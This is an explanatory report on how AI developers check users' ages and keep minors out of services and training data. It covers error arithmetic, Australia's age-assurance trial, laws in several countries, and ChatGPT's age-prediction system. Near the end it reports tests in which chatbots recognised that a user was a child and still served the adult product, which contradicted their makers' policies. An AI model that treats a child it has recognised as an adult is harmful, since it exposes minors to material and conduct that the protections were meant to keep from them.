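# How reliably AI developers can exclude minors from training data and from their services

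## What excluding minors means and how its errors are counted

AI developers face two demands about children. One is to keep people below a certain age off a service, or out of the parts meant only for adults. The other is to keep children's words and pictures out of training data, the text, images and conversations from which a model learns. The demands overlap when a company trains on its users' conversations, because it has to know which users are children to leave their conversations out. But a photograph of a toddler on a family blog can also end up in a training set, and checking the ages of a chatbot's users won't catch it.

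"Minor" usually means a person under 18, but lawmakers and companies also set age limits at 13 and 16. Many online services require account holders to be at least 13. Australia chose 16 for social media, and 18 is the usual limit for pornography and gambling. A single service can have two limits, for example by refusing children under 13 and giving 13- to 17-year-olds a different product from the one adults get.

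A full ban bars anyone below the age limit from holding an account. A restricted version admits teenagers but limits what they can do. For example, a chatbot might refuse sexual role-play or let a parent set the hours of use. Mistaking an adult for a minor does more harm under a ban, because the adult loses the account and everything in it until they can prove their age. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version is only inconvenienced by its restrictions for a while. Teenagers probably also have more reason to lie about their age to a service that would otherwise shut them out.

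### Four ways to learn someone's age

Age assurance is any process that establishes a person's age or age range. It covers four methods, which use different kinds of evidence.

In self-declaration, the user states an age or birth date, for example by ticking a box marked "I am over 18", and no one checks it.

Age verification checks a person's age against a record. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), the final report of a national trial in Australia, describes three steps: finding a date of birth in an authoritative source, linking it to the right person, and telling the service whether that person is old enough. For example, a user might photograph a passport and take a selfie. Software would match the two faces, and the chatbot company would receive only the answer "over 18: yes".

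Age estimation means guessing a person's age from a physical feature, usually the face. A user looks into the camera, and a statistical model returns a result such as "likely over 16" without requiring the user's identity. Some vendors estimate age from voices or hand movements.

Age inference uses existing information about a person or an account. An email address that someone has used for twenty years almost certainly belongs to an adult. A record that places someone in the eighth year of school suggests that they are a minor.

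The line between estimation and inference is a little blurry in practice. According to a correction on the web page for the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, uses behavioural information for its age estimation, not biometric information as the published report had stated. Under the definitions above, Snap's method is inference.

### Missed minors and wrongly restricted adults

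All these checks end by sorting people into "old enough" and "not old enough", so they can go wrong in two ways. A missed minor is a minor whom the system treats as old enough. A wrongly restricted adult is an adult whom the system treats as a minor. (Where the line is 13 or 16, the "adult" may be a 14- or 17-year-old who has already passed it. The arithmetic is the same.)

Technical sources usually call these errors false positives and false negatives, but they differ on which is which, depending on what the tester counts as a "positive". If a positive result means "old enough", a missed minor is a false positive. The Age Check Certification Scheme uses this convention when it warns that strict settings for age estimation make "false negatives" inevitable, meaning that eligible people are turned away. The face benchmark of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses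 it too. But an engineer who builds a classifier to detect children will naturally count "child" as the positive result, so a false positive is an adult flagged as a child. A "false positive rate of 1%" can therefore mean that 1% of children get through or that 1% of adults are locked out. The best age verification systems in the Australian trial had a false positive rate of 2.95% and a false negative rate of 3.07%, so confusing the two would make little difference. With most systems the two rates are further apart.

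The two error rates are often far apart on purpose. For any one system, a stricter threshold misses fewer minors but wrongly restricts more adults. A service that must exclude under-18s can set a challenge age of 25, so that anyone whose estimated age is below 25 has to prove their age another way. This stops most 17-year-olds from passing on the estimate alone, but it also makes many 22-year-olds provide further proof. The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age without either a margin of error or a buffer of this kind.

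A company cannot tell from error rates alone how many people its age check will get wrong, or who they will be. It also needs to know the base rate, which is the share of its users who are minors. As an invented example, suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its check misses 10% of those minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults.

That gives 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults. The check catches 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults. The service treats the remaining accounts as adult. These belong to 855,000 actual adults and the 10,000 missed minors, who make up about 1.2% of the group.

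Now keep the same check, with the same error rates, and suppose that only 2% of the users are minors.

| Invented example, 1,000,000 accounts | 10% are minors | 2% are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Adults | 900,000 | 980,000 |
| Missed minors | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Minors correctly flagged | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Wrongly restricted adults | 45,000 | 49,000 |
| Adults as a share of flagged accounts | 33% | 73% |
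| Minors as a share of accounts treated as adult | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The check's error rates are the same, but nearly three quarters of the people it flags are now adults. In general, if *p* is the share of minors among users, *m* the share of minors missed and *f* the share of adults flagged, then adults make up *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*] of the flagged accounts. As *p* shrinks toward zero, this fraction approaches 1, even if *m* and *f* are small.

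A single accuracy figure hides all of this. The check classifies 94.5% of accounts correctly in the first case and 94.9% in the second, so it looks slightly better in the second. A company that treated everyone as an adult would score 90% in the first case and 98% in the second, so when minors are a small enough share of accounts, it would beat the check on accuracy while missing every minor.

Companies also don't know *p*. Minors who want an account have a reason to give a false birth date, so the ages in account records are unreliable for the very users the company is trying to exclude. A company can ask flagged users to prove their age by a stronger method and count how many are adults. Some won't complete the check, though, and the company can't tell whether they were minors or adults who didn't bother.

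With a billion users, every count in the table grows a thousandfold. At a 10% base rate, the hypothetical check would miss 10 million minors and wrongly restrict 45 million adults. At 2%, it would miss 2 million minors and wrongly restrict 49 million adults. If a tenth of those adults asked for a human to review their identity documents, the company would have to read and then delete nearly five million documents. To wrongly restrict fewer than one million adults, the check could err on only about 0.1% of them, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example. A company of this size has to plan for large numbers of both errors whatever method it picks.

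The two errors also have different consequences in the two tasks. Both harm someone when a developer is controlling access to a service. But if the developer wrongly treats an adult as a minor when selecting training data, it only loses some conversations it could have trained on, and the adult loses nothing. The figure to watch for training data is the last row of the table, the minors who remain in the pool the company believes to be adult. A developer can therefore set a much stricter threshold for choosing training data than for granting access, and a single setting for both is likely to be wrong for at least one.

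### The Australian trial

The error rates above are invented because real ones are hard to get from anyone other than the firms that sell the checks. The Australian trial was an attempt to fix that. The federal government commissioned it, and the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that certifies age-check products, ran it. According to a briefing by the Department of Infrastructure, the trial aimed from the start to keep under-18s away from online pornography and to keep children below a minimum age, somewhere between 13 and 16, off social media. The final report, dated August 2025, runs to ten volumes and covers more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, by the Australian Government's count. These include age verification, estimation and inference, combinations of them in sequence (successive validation), parental controls and parental consent.

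Each vendor filled in a "practice statement" describing what its product does and how it handles data. Staff compared these statements with the vendors' websites and privacy policies, and interviewed the vendors. They ran automated tests on facial images at the 13, 16 and 18 thresholds. They also tested systems in 11 schools across five states and territories, with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants, and used mystery shoppers, including adults who posed as underage users and tried disguises or unusual lighting. Age verification alone accounted for 9,420 tests in schools and 2,514 by mystery shoppers. The criteria included accuracy, reliability, ease of use, bias, privacy, and resistance to tricks such as holding a photograph up to the camera.

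The Age Check Certification Scheme aimed for at least 1,067 participants in its trial, which gives a margin of three percentage points at 95% confidence. (The formula printed in the report, *Z*²/*E*², would give about 4,270. The 1,067 comes from the usual version, which multiplies by *q*(1 − *q*), with the proportion *q* set at one half.) For an error rate near 3%, the margin is about one point if all those participants are on the same side of the age threshold. That is respectable for a field trial, but on a service with 900 million adults, one point is nine million people, so even a careful national trial leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many people the largest services would misclassify.

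The trial also graded products' maturity using Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (basic research) through 7 (a pilot shown to work in an operational setting) to 9 (a proven system ready for full commercial use). Vendors stated their own level when they applied, and the detailed evaluation concentrated on products at level 7 or above. Most met that threshold. *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*, an article in the biometrics trade publication Biometric Update, counts 21 of 29 age verification providers at level 8 or 9, though the main report's statistics give 24 providers. Results were less favourable for checks in app stores or on devices, where the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part J* found that the maturity of many solutions was overstated. A high readiness level also doesn't establish accuracy, since a product can be at level 9 because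 customers have used it for years and still miss many 17-year-olds.

The design of the Age Check Certification Scheme's tests limits how much weight the results can bear. The Scheme reasoned that a sample of products was enough to find out whether age estimation works, and it did not set out to establish that every product works as its vendor claims. It published no league tables and warned against comparing accuracy figures across methods, since the inputs and measurements differ. It also sent each vendor a draft of its test report and published the final version only after the vendor agreed with the findings. This gave vendors more leverage than the normal practice of letting firms correct factual errors.

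### The dispute over the headline

The trial's first headline finding was that "age assurance can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively". The version the project team presented in June 2025 used the words "private, robust and effective". The sharpest public criticism came from Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose chair, John Pane, sat on the trial's Stakeholder Advisory Board as a privacy expert. He resigned in mid-August 2025 over the preliminary findings. Tim Levy of Qoria, a company that sells child-safety technology, had already left, claiming a disconnect between the early results and the findings, according to Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole*.

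Pane's group complained that the project team struggled to explain what "private", "robust" and "effective" meant, and that its only substantive explanation of privacy was "confidentiality". The group also objected that the data behind the findings were not public, and accused the team of judging vendors' privacy practices merely by whether they had a privacy policy. It was appalled by the trial's own report that some vendors were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace a person's age check later, which means keeping data that nobody had asked them to keep. After the final report came out, Electronic Frontiers Australia added that the headline was an aspiration and was not true of all the methods tested.

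The trial's project director, Tony Allen, replied briefly through Biometric Update, saying that he welcomed the statement and believed that "all the points that they have raised have been fully addressed" in the full report. The government had not yet published that report, so outsiders could not check his claim. The report, now public, fully addresses some of the points but not others.

The complaint about missing data no longer applies, because the Age Assurance Technology Trial website now offers datasets of the test results. The complaint about privacy policies was partly unfair. The Age Check Certification Scheme compared each policy with the vendor's practice statement and with the data flows, retention and consent that testers observed, and it flagged mismatches.

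Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), shared the critics' doubts about whether anyone had shown the products to be private. In April 2025 it told the trial team that its wording risked implying legal compliance that nobody had tested. It pointed out that the trial's own evaluation plan had called a comprehensive privacy assessment "not feasible" and had put technical testing of privacy protection out of scope. In June it commented on the preliminary findings that there had been "no formal assessment of compliance with relevant legislation". The critics did not know about these exchanges, which became public only in 2026 through a freedom of information request.

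The regulator's pressure seems to have had some effect. The draft findings it saw in April stated that the analysis "demonstrates how they are secure, privacy-preserving, robust and effective", and the final report changed "are" to "can be". The final report also opens with a warning that it is not a test of conformity with Australian law and gives no clearance to any of the 48 participants. It kept the headline, however. *Australia privacy regulator flags age assurance trial claims* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the regulator was still unhappy with the draft final report, writing that its "overarching concerns remain regarding the conclusive references to privacy". Electronic Frontiers Australia was right on this point. The evidence supports the conclusion that many vendors designed their products with privacy in mind and that testers mostly saw them behave accordingly, but nobody audited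 them against the privacy law that will apply to them.

I think "effectively" is the weaker of the two words on the trial's own terms, because the Age Check Certification Scheme declined to set an acceptable level of accuracy. It reasonably considered this a policy question, but without such a level we can't tell whether a check that wrongly restricts 5% of adults is effective. Biometric Update defended the headline by pointing out that the trial only tested feasibility, so a single deployable product would have justified a yes. That is a fair reading of the scope, but it means a developer can learn very little from the headline about how many minors a given product will miss. The Australian Government nonetheless announced that the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians" from explicit content, although the trial did not measure that outcome.

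In April 2026 Electronic Frontiers Australia claimed that the report left out how easily people can get round the checks, by technical means or with someone else's help. Biometric Update's *In Australia, platforms skirt age laws* replied that circumvention was never in scope. Both claims were overstated, because the Age Check Certification Scheme lists circumvention among its criteria, and testers tried still photographs, face coverings and altered images. But the tests it lists do not include an older friend sitting the check for a child, which is surely an obvious workaround.

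By the time Australia's social media law had been in force for four months, a survey had found that 70% of the under-16s who had accounts on Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok before the law took effect still had access. Electronic Frontiers Australia took this as proof that the whole approach fails, while Biometric Update blamed the platforms for not using the age-check tools. The figure can't be used to settle this disagreement, because it combines minors whom a check wrongly passed with minors who were never checked. A trial of an age check counts only the first group. A company that reports only its check's error rate also leaves out the second group, even though those children still have their accounts too.

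## Finding out what the law requires

If a chatbot's age check misses 10% of minors, as in the invented example above, whether the company has broken the law depends on what the law requires. Some laws require a result, such as children not seeing pornography. Others require a method of a certain quality, or a reasonable effort. Many American laws impose duties only once a company knows that a user is a child.

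### Result, method, effort and knowledge

Few laws judge developers by results alone, because no check catches every minor. A law that tolerated no minors at all would put every large service in breach the day it came into force, and the regulator would in effect choose which ones to punish.

Section 81 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services that publish their own pornography, is the closest thing in force to a legal test based on results. Since January 2025 these services have had to ensure that children are "not normally able to encounter" it. Because of the word "normally", one determined 16-year-old getting through doesn't put a site in breach, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for a breach.

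Section 81 also requires the service to use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at determining whether a particular user is a child. Since July 2025 the same requirement has applied to social media and other services where users share content, if they allow pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, published guidance on the meaning of "highly effective" in January 2025. Its criteria are whether a check is accurate in test conditions, whether it is robust in real ones (including when users try to cheat), whether its results are reproducible and based on trustworthy evidence, and whether it is fair to different groups of people. Ofcom accepts that photo-ID matching, facial age estimation, credit card checks and several other methods can qualify, and it rules out self-declaration. It set no pass rate, so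 the company that misses 10% of minors can't tell from the guidance alone whether it complies. The company has to gather evidence on each criterion and defend the settings it chose. The Act also covers how a service uses its check, so a service could fail to comply if it used a good face estimator with a careless threshold.

Under Australia's social media law, compliance depends on a platform's efforts. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from creating or keeping accounts. Fraser and Griffiths noted in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament, that the bill left the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to write guidelines on those steps. eSafety published the guidelines in September 2025 and its first compliance update in March 2026.

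Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi (2026), in *Social media minimum age restrictions*, a note from the law firm Clayton Utz, drew out the practical content of that update:

- Self-declaration at sign-up is not enough on its own.
- A platform should not let users retry the same method over and over. If there are still signs that someone is under 16, it has to move them to a stronger check.
- A user who has already given an age under 16 should not be able to raise it to keep the account. Some platforms had invited such users to do this with a face scan, which is least reliable for people close to 16.
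- Parents need an accessible way to report an underage account.

None of these requirements sets an error rate, so a platform that misses 10% of minors on the first check might comply if it follows up on doubtful cases, while one that misses 3% might not if parents can't find the reporting form.

The maximum fine is A$54.6 million, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*. Older sources give A$49.5 million because the law sets the fine at 150,000 "penalty units", and the dollar value of a unit has since risen. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum, although no platform had yet been fined (Sadler, *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban as maximum penalty doubled*).

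Under American law, a company's duties often depend on whether it knows that a user is a minor. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers services directed at children under 13, and other services only if they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's personal information. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. If an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. Knowledge tests give companies a reason not to check ages, because a company that never checks will know of fewer minors among its users.

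### Rules that reach chatbots

Most chatbots fall outside Australia's under-16 law, which covers services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with each other and post material. They fall instead under the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which industry associations drafted and eSafety registered. The codes covering most chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026. eSafety explained that companion chatbots must either stop generating sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or use "appropriate age assurance". A developer that removes the content for everyone therefore doesn't need to know anyone's age. The penalty of up to A$49.5 million is for disobeying a direction to comply, so a company normally gets a warning first.

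On 25 November 2026, Parliament voted to replace the codes by passing the Digital Duty of Care Act, which covers AI chatbots and carries fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue (McGuirk, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The Act also gives users the right to sue, according to *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026). The September draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Government, 2026), would require services to provide a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is again a test of effort. The draft delayed both the new duty and the repeal of the codes until twelve months after Royal Assent. If Parliament kept that timetable, the codes will govern chatbots until about the end of 2027.

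The lower house also expanded the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. The amendment would not stop children from using AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. So Australia bars under-16s from social media accounts but asks chatbot developers only to keep certain material and behaviour away from children.

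The UK's Online Safety Act has gaps in its coverage of chatbots. It applies to services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that lets users share the characters they create is covered, but one that only talks to a single user, without searching the web, may not be. The Act's pornography duty also excludes text-only material, so sexual role-play in text can fall outside it. Where the Act applies, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

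In February 2026 the government promised an amendment to cover "chatbots not currently in scope", according to a notice reproduced by the legal blog obiterj (2026). That amendment concerned illegal content and would not by itself require a chatbot to check ages. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026), gave ministers broader powers. They can now order specified services to "prevent or restrict access" by children, and a late change means they "must" use the power, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Breaches could again cost up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

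The resulting rules are still to come. The package announced in July included compulsory breaks from AI chatbots for under-18s, but Figueiredo (2026), in *Latest UK social media safety package leaves plenty of questions unanswered*, found it unclear which services it covers and how it will fit with Ofcom's existing regime. Developers in the UK know that more duties are coming but do not yet know whether these will include a "highly effective" age check before users can access a service.

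In the United States the rules vary by state. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August and warned that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose called age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media, and preferred parental controls and targeted safeguards. New York's legislature took the opposite view in June, when it passed S 9051. The bill would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). It needs the governor's signature to become law. Under such bills, a company whose product isn't defined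 as a "companion" has no ban to enforce. Technology companies have been trying to get some of their key products exempted, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*.

Other states want app stores or operating systems to supply the age. Utah passed the first app-store law in March 2025, and a federal judge blocked a similar one in Texas that December, days before it was due to start. California's AB 1043, as signed in October 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whoever sets up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system passes an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) to any app that requests it. Developers must request the bracket, and the law then treats them as having actual knowledge of it. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones. Nobody checks the age entered, so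 a self-declared age will be enough to trigger a developer's duties in California, although Ofcom and eSafety would not accept it as proof that a user is old enough.

Congress has not settled on a federal rule. The House passed a package of child safety bills on 29 June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some of which address chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Individual senators have also introduced chatbot bills, including one from Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News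 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The European Union has no minimum age for chatbots. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The top fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors' privacy and safety, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. But it defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a one-to-one chatbot doesn't obviously do. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

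### Children's data in training sets

The rules described so far do not cover what a developer may train on. In the United States, the main federal rule is COPPA, which requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company collects or uses the personal information of a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. Under the amended rule, parents must be able to refuse disclosure of their child's information to third parties and still let the child use the service, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated in the text accompanying the amendments that disclosure to train AI is not integral. A homework app therefore needs separate parental consent to pass children's conversations to an AI company for training.

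The separate consent is required only when the data goes to another company. A developer that trains on conversations with its own users under 13 still needs parental consent, but gets it as part of the general consent to collect and use the child's data. The amended rule also forbids keeping that data indefinitely, which is a problem for a developer that wants to reuse a training set for later models. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate, and the FTC can also seek orders to delete data and models.

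COPPA covers only information that a service collects online from a child under 13. It doesn't protect a 14-year-old's conversations, or a photo of a toddler that the father posts and a developer later scrapes.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover that picture, because it protects any identifiable person's data, whoever posted it, but it doesn't ban training on children's data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a developer may sometimes train on personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interests". The developer must then show that people's interests don't outweigh its own, and the GDPR specifically mentions children's interests as ones that may. If a service relies on consent instead, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though countries can lower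 that age to as little as 13. Fines go up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the UK, children can consent to the use of their data from age 13, but ministers can now set that age anywhere up to 16. According to Digital Watch's *UK children's bill advances with new online safety powers*, the amendments to the bill also allowed for age verification rules for that consent.

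### Checking ages while collecting less

A company can't treat children differently without collecting information about all its users to find out which ones are children. The GDPR limits personal data to what is "necessary" for its purpose. The Digital Services Act specifies that its duty towards minors doesn't oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Yet Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age check. A developer in Europe can therefore be penalised under the GDPR for checking ages too little or for collecting too much data.

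Australia's social media law requires platforms to take reasonable steps against under-16 accounts, but it also limits the information they can collect. Platforms may not require a government identity document as the only way to prove age, and the minister can list other kinds of information that they must not collect. Breaking these limits carries the same maximum penalty as failing to take reasonable steps. Under the September draft of the duty of care, a company deciding whether a safety measure was "reasonably practicable" would weigh its impact on the privacy an ordinary person expects, including whether that impact was "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. A developer could use this to argue against demanding everyone's passport, but it would have to guess where a court would draw the line.

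Under COPPA, a company might need a parent's permission to run the scan that tells it the user is a child, because the 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers, such as templates of a face or voice, to the information that needs parental consent. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not take enforcement action over information collected solely to determine age, if the company deletes it promptly and meets other conditions. This helps, but it doesn't change the rule, and state attorneys general can also sue under COPPA.

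Technical measures can reduce the amount of data an age check needs, but they can't remove a legal risk that comes with filtering training data. If a developer sets a stricter threshold for training data than for access, it will have a record of users it suspected of being children but still treated as adults. COPPA's rule doesn't say how strong a suspicion must be to count as "actual knowledge", so a developer that is careful about training data may be creating evidence against itself on access.

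## Asking for a birth date and predicting age from use

Nearly every age check starts by asking for a birth date, because this costs almost nothing and gives the right age for everyone who answers honestly. A 15-year-old who gives ChatGPT her real birth date gets its teenage version, so OpenAI doesn't need to predict her age from how she uses it.

Many children give a false date. In 2022 Ofcom published survey research estimating that about a third of UK children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account age of 18 or over. Some of them may never have claimed to be adults, because a child who signs up at 8 and claims to be 13 will have an account age of 18 when she turns 13. A false date given to meet the minimum age therefore eventually gets her past adult age limits too. The rate may be different for chatbots, which are newer, so children's accounts have had less time to age.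 Either way, many children use them. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used ChatGPT.

These errors almost always overstate users' ages, because children have reasons to claim to be older and few adults have a reason to claim to be 15. So a company can safely believe a user who declares an age under 18, but it learns much less from one who declares an age over 18.

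Auditors have still accepted declared ages. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits profiling-based advertising to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under the Act, Meta's auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had stated. On that interpretation, a platform can pass an audit while showing profiling-based advertising to a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19.

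### How a prediction system works

Developers use age inference to find minors among the users who say they are adults. They start with accounts whose holders' ages they know or think they know, and record signals about each one, such as how old the account is, when its holder is active and what they talk about. A statistical model learns which signals are more common in minors' accounts, then gives every other account a score, roughly the probability that the holder is under 18.

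Here is an invented example. If 10% of users are minors, the odds that a new user is one are 1 to 9. Suppose minors are six times as likely as adults to ask for help with school exercises. An account that does this has odds of 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%. Suppose the account also goes quiet during school hours, a pattern twice as common among minors. The odds rise to 12 to 9, or 57%. If only 2% of users were minors, the same two signals would give odds of 12 to 49, or about 20%. (Multiplying like this assumes that the signals are independent. They aren't, because pupils with homework are also the people who are in class all day, so a real model has to learn the combinations from data.)

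The developer then picks a threshold. At 50%, the account in the first example moves to the teenage version once the second signal appears.

The developer also needs a default for accounts it knows little about. The model will score an account with three messages close to the base rate, whatever the owner's age. The developer can treat such accounts as belonging to adults or to minors until the evidence indicates otherwise. It runs the model again as messages accumulate, so an account can cross the threshold in either direction months after sign-up.

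### ChatGPT's system

OpenAI started rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. Its launch post, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated.

A flagged account stays open, but ChatGPT reduces its exposure to graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. An adult flagged by mistake can regain full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company, though a minor can use the same check to try again to pass as an adult. OpenAI says it will "default to a safer experience" when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

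On 18 August 2026 OpenAI turned the restrictions into a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens. It is the default for anyone who declares an age of 13 to 17 and anyone whom the prediction system places under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The chatbot should not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break, and they or their parents can set quiet hours when the chatbot is unavailable. A prediction now changes the chatbot's manner as well as the topics it will discuss, so an adult wrongly placed under 18 will probably notice sooner.

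By late November, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also gave the general topics a user talks about as an example of a signal used to predict age. The January post did not mention topics, although "usage patterns" might have covered them. The page also says that predictions change over time, so an account can move from the adult version to the teenage one. The account holder then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

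The appeal has become a little more demanding. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once its user has verified their age, so an adult who dislikes being profiled can end it by verifying. Adults can do this at any time after the system has moved them into the teenage version, but they may not be able to do it beforehand, because OpenAI doesn't offer verification to every account.

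### How often it is wrong

OpenAI did not publish an error rate in either document. It did not say what share of minors the system misses, what share of adults it restricts, what score leads it to flag an account, or how it established the true ages of the people it tested the system on. It also did not report how many adults had appealed successfully, which would give a minimum for the number wrongly restricted.

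The only public error rate for ChatGPT's age-prediction system comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. The system was at one point classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to accounts of that report in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Both outlets put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so a 12% error rate across all of them would place about 12 million of them in the adult version. The Journal was reporting on OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica, which the company had just postponed indefinitely.

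Neither outlet reported who measured the 12%, on which accounts, or how many adults the system was wrongly restricting at the same setting. Without the number of adults, the 12% is of little use for judging the system's quality, because OpenAI could have reached almost any rate of missed minors by moving the threshold. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The first claim is hard to check because there is no published industry standard for predicting age from chatbot use.

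There is even less evidence about wrongly restricted adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who had been placed in the teenage version after the global rollout and resented having to give up more personal information to get out. Complaints like these show that the error happens but not how often, since even a system that wrongly restricted one adult in a thousand would produce many of them.

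The most direct outside test came in October 2026 from the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Over a week, testers using accounts registered to adults sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to its teenage version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with remarks about what 13-year-olds are like, but the accounts stayed adult.

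This test doesn't give an error rate, because the testers were posing as children and the rest of their behaviour, such as the hours they kept, may have looked adult. A week might also be less time than the system needs. But the explicit statements of age are hard to explain away. The language model that writes the replies evidently processed the user's age, while the separate system that classifies accounts either didn't receive that information or gave it little weight. A company might reasonably distrust a single "I'm 13", which could come from a novelist or from a parent typing for a child, but it has less reason to distrust several such statements alongside a week of middle-school homework.

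The test also shows that OpenAI's "safer experience" default must be narrow. If it covered every account with incomplete information, the test accounts should have started in the teenage version or moved there once the evidence became mixed. A declared adult age seems to be enough to keep an account in the adult version until the score indicates a minor.

ChatGPT was probably not unusual in this. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, a February 2026 study of AI chatbots, found that they could estimate a user's age but took no action when they identified a child, which contradicted the companies' own policies. The study included a proof-of-concept chatbot that did act on its estimate. So the software has, in a sense, already found some of the minors it misses, and catching them requires connecting the age estimate to a response. Where a law such as California's SB 243 applies once an operator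 "knows" that a user is a minor, a chat log in which the product discusses the user being 13 also makes it harder for the operator to argue that it didn't know.

Behavioural signals are also less reliable on shared devices, and reading the chats can't entirely fix this. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a minor using a shared device or family computer can inherit an adult's profile. A long-standing account that a parent uses mostly for work will look adult to the model even when a minor is typing.

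### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its Claude app. In December 2025 it wrote that users must confirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over, that its classifiers flag conversations in which a user says they are younger, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It said it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs in conversation that a user is underage. Because a flagged user could lose their account, Anthropic has reason to want stronger evidence than OpenAI needs to turn on some content restrictions.

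Character.AI, whose users talk with fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. It announced that it would enforce the ban with its own age-prediction model and outside tools, including Persona.

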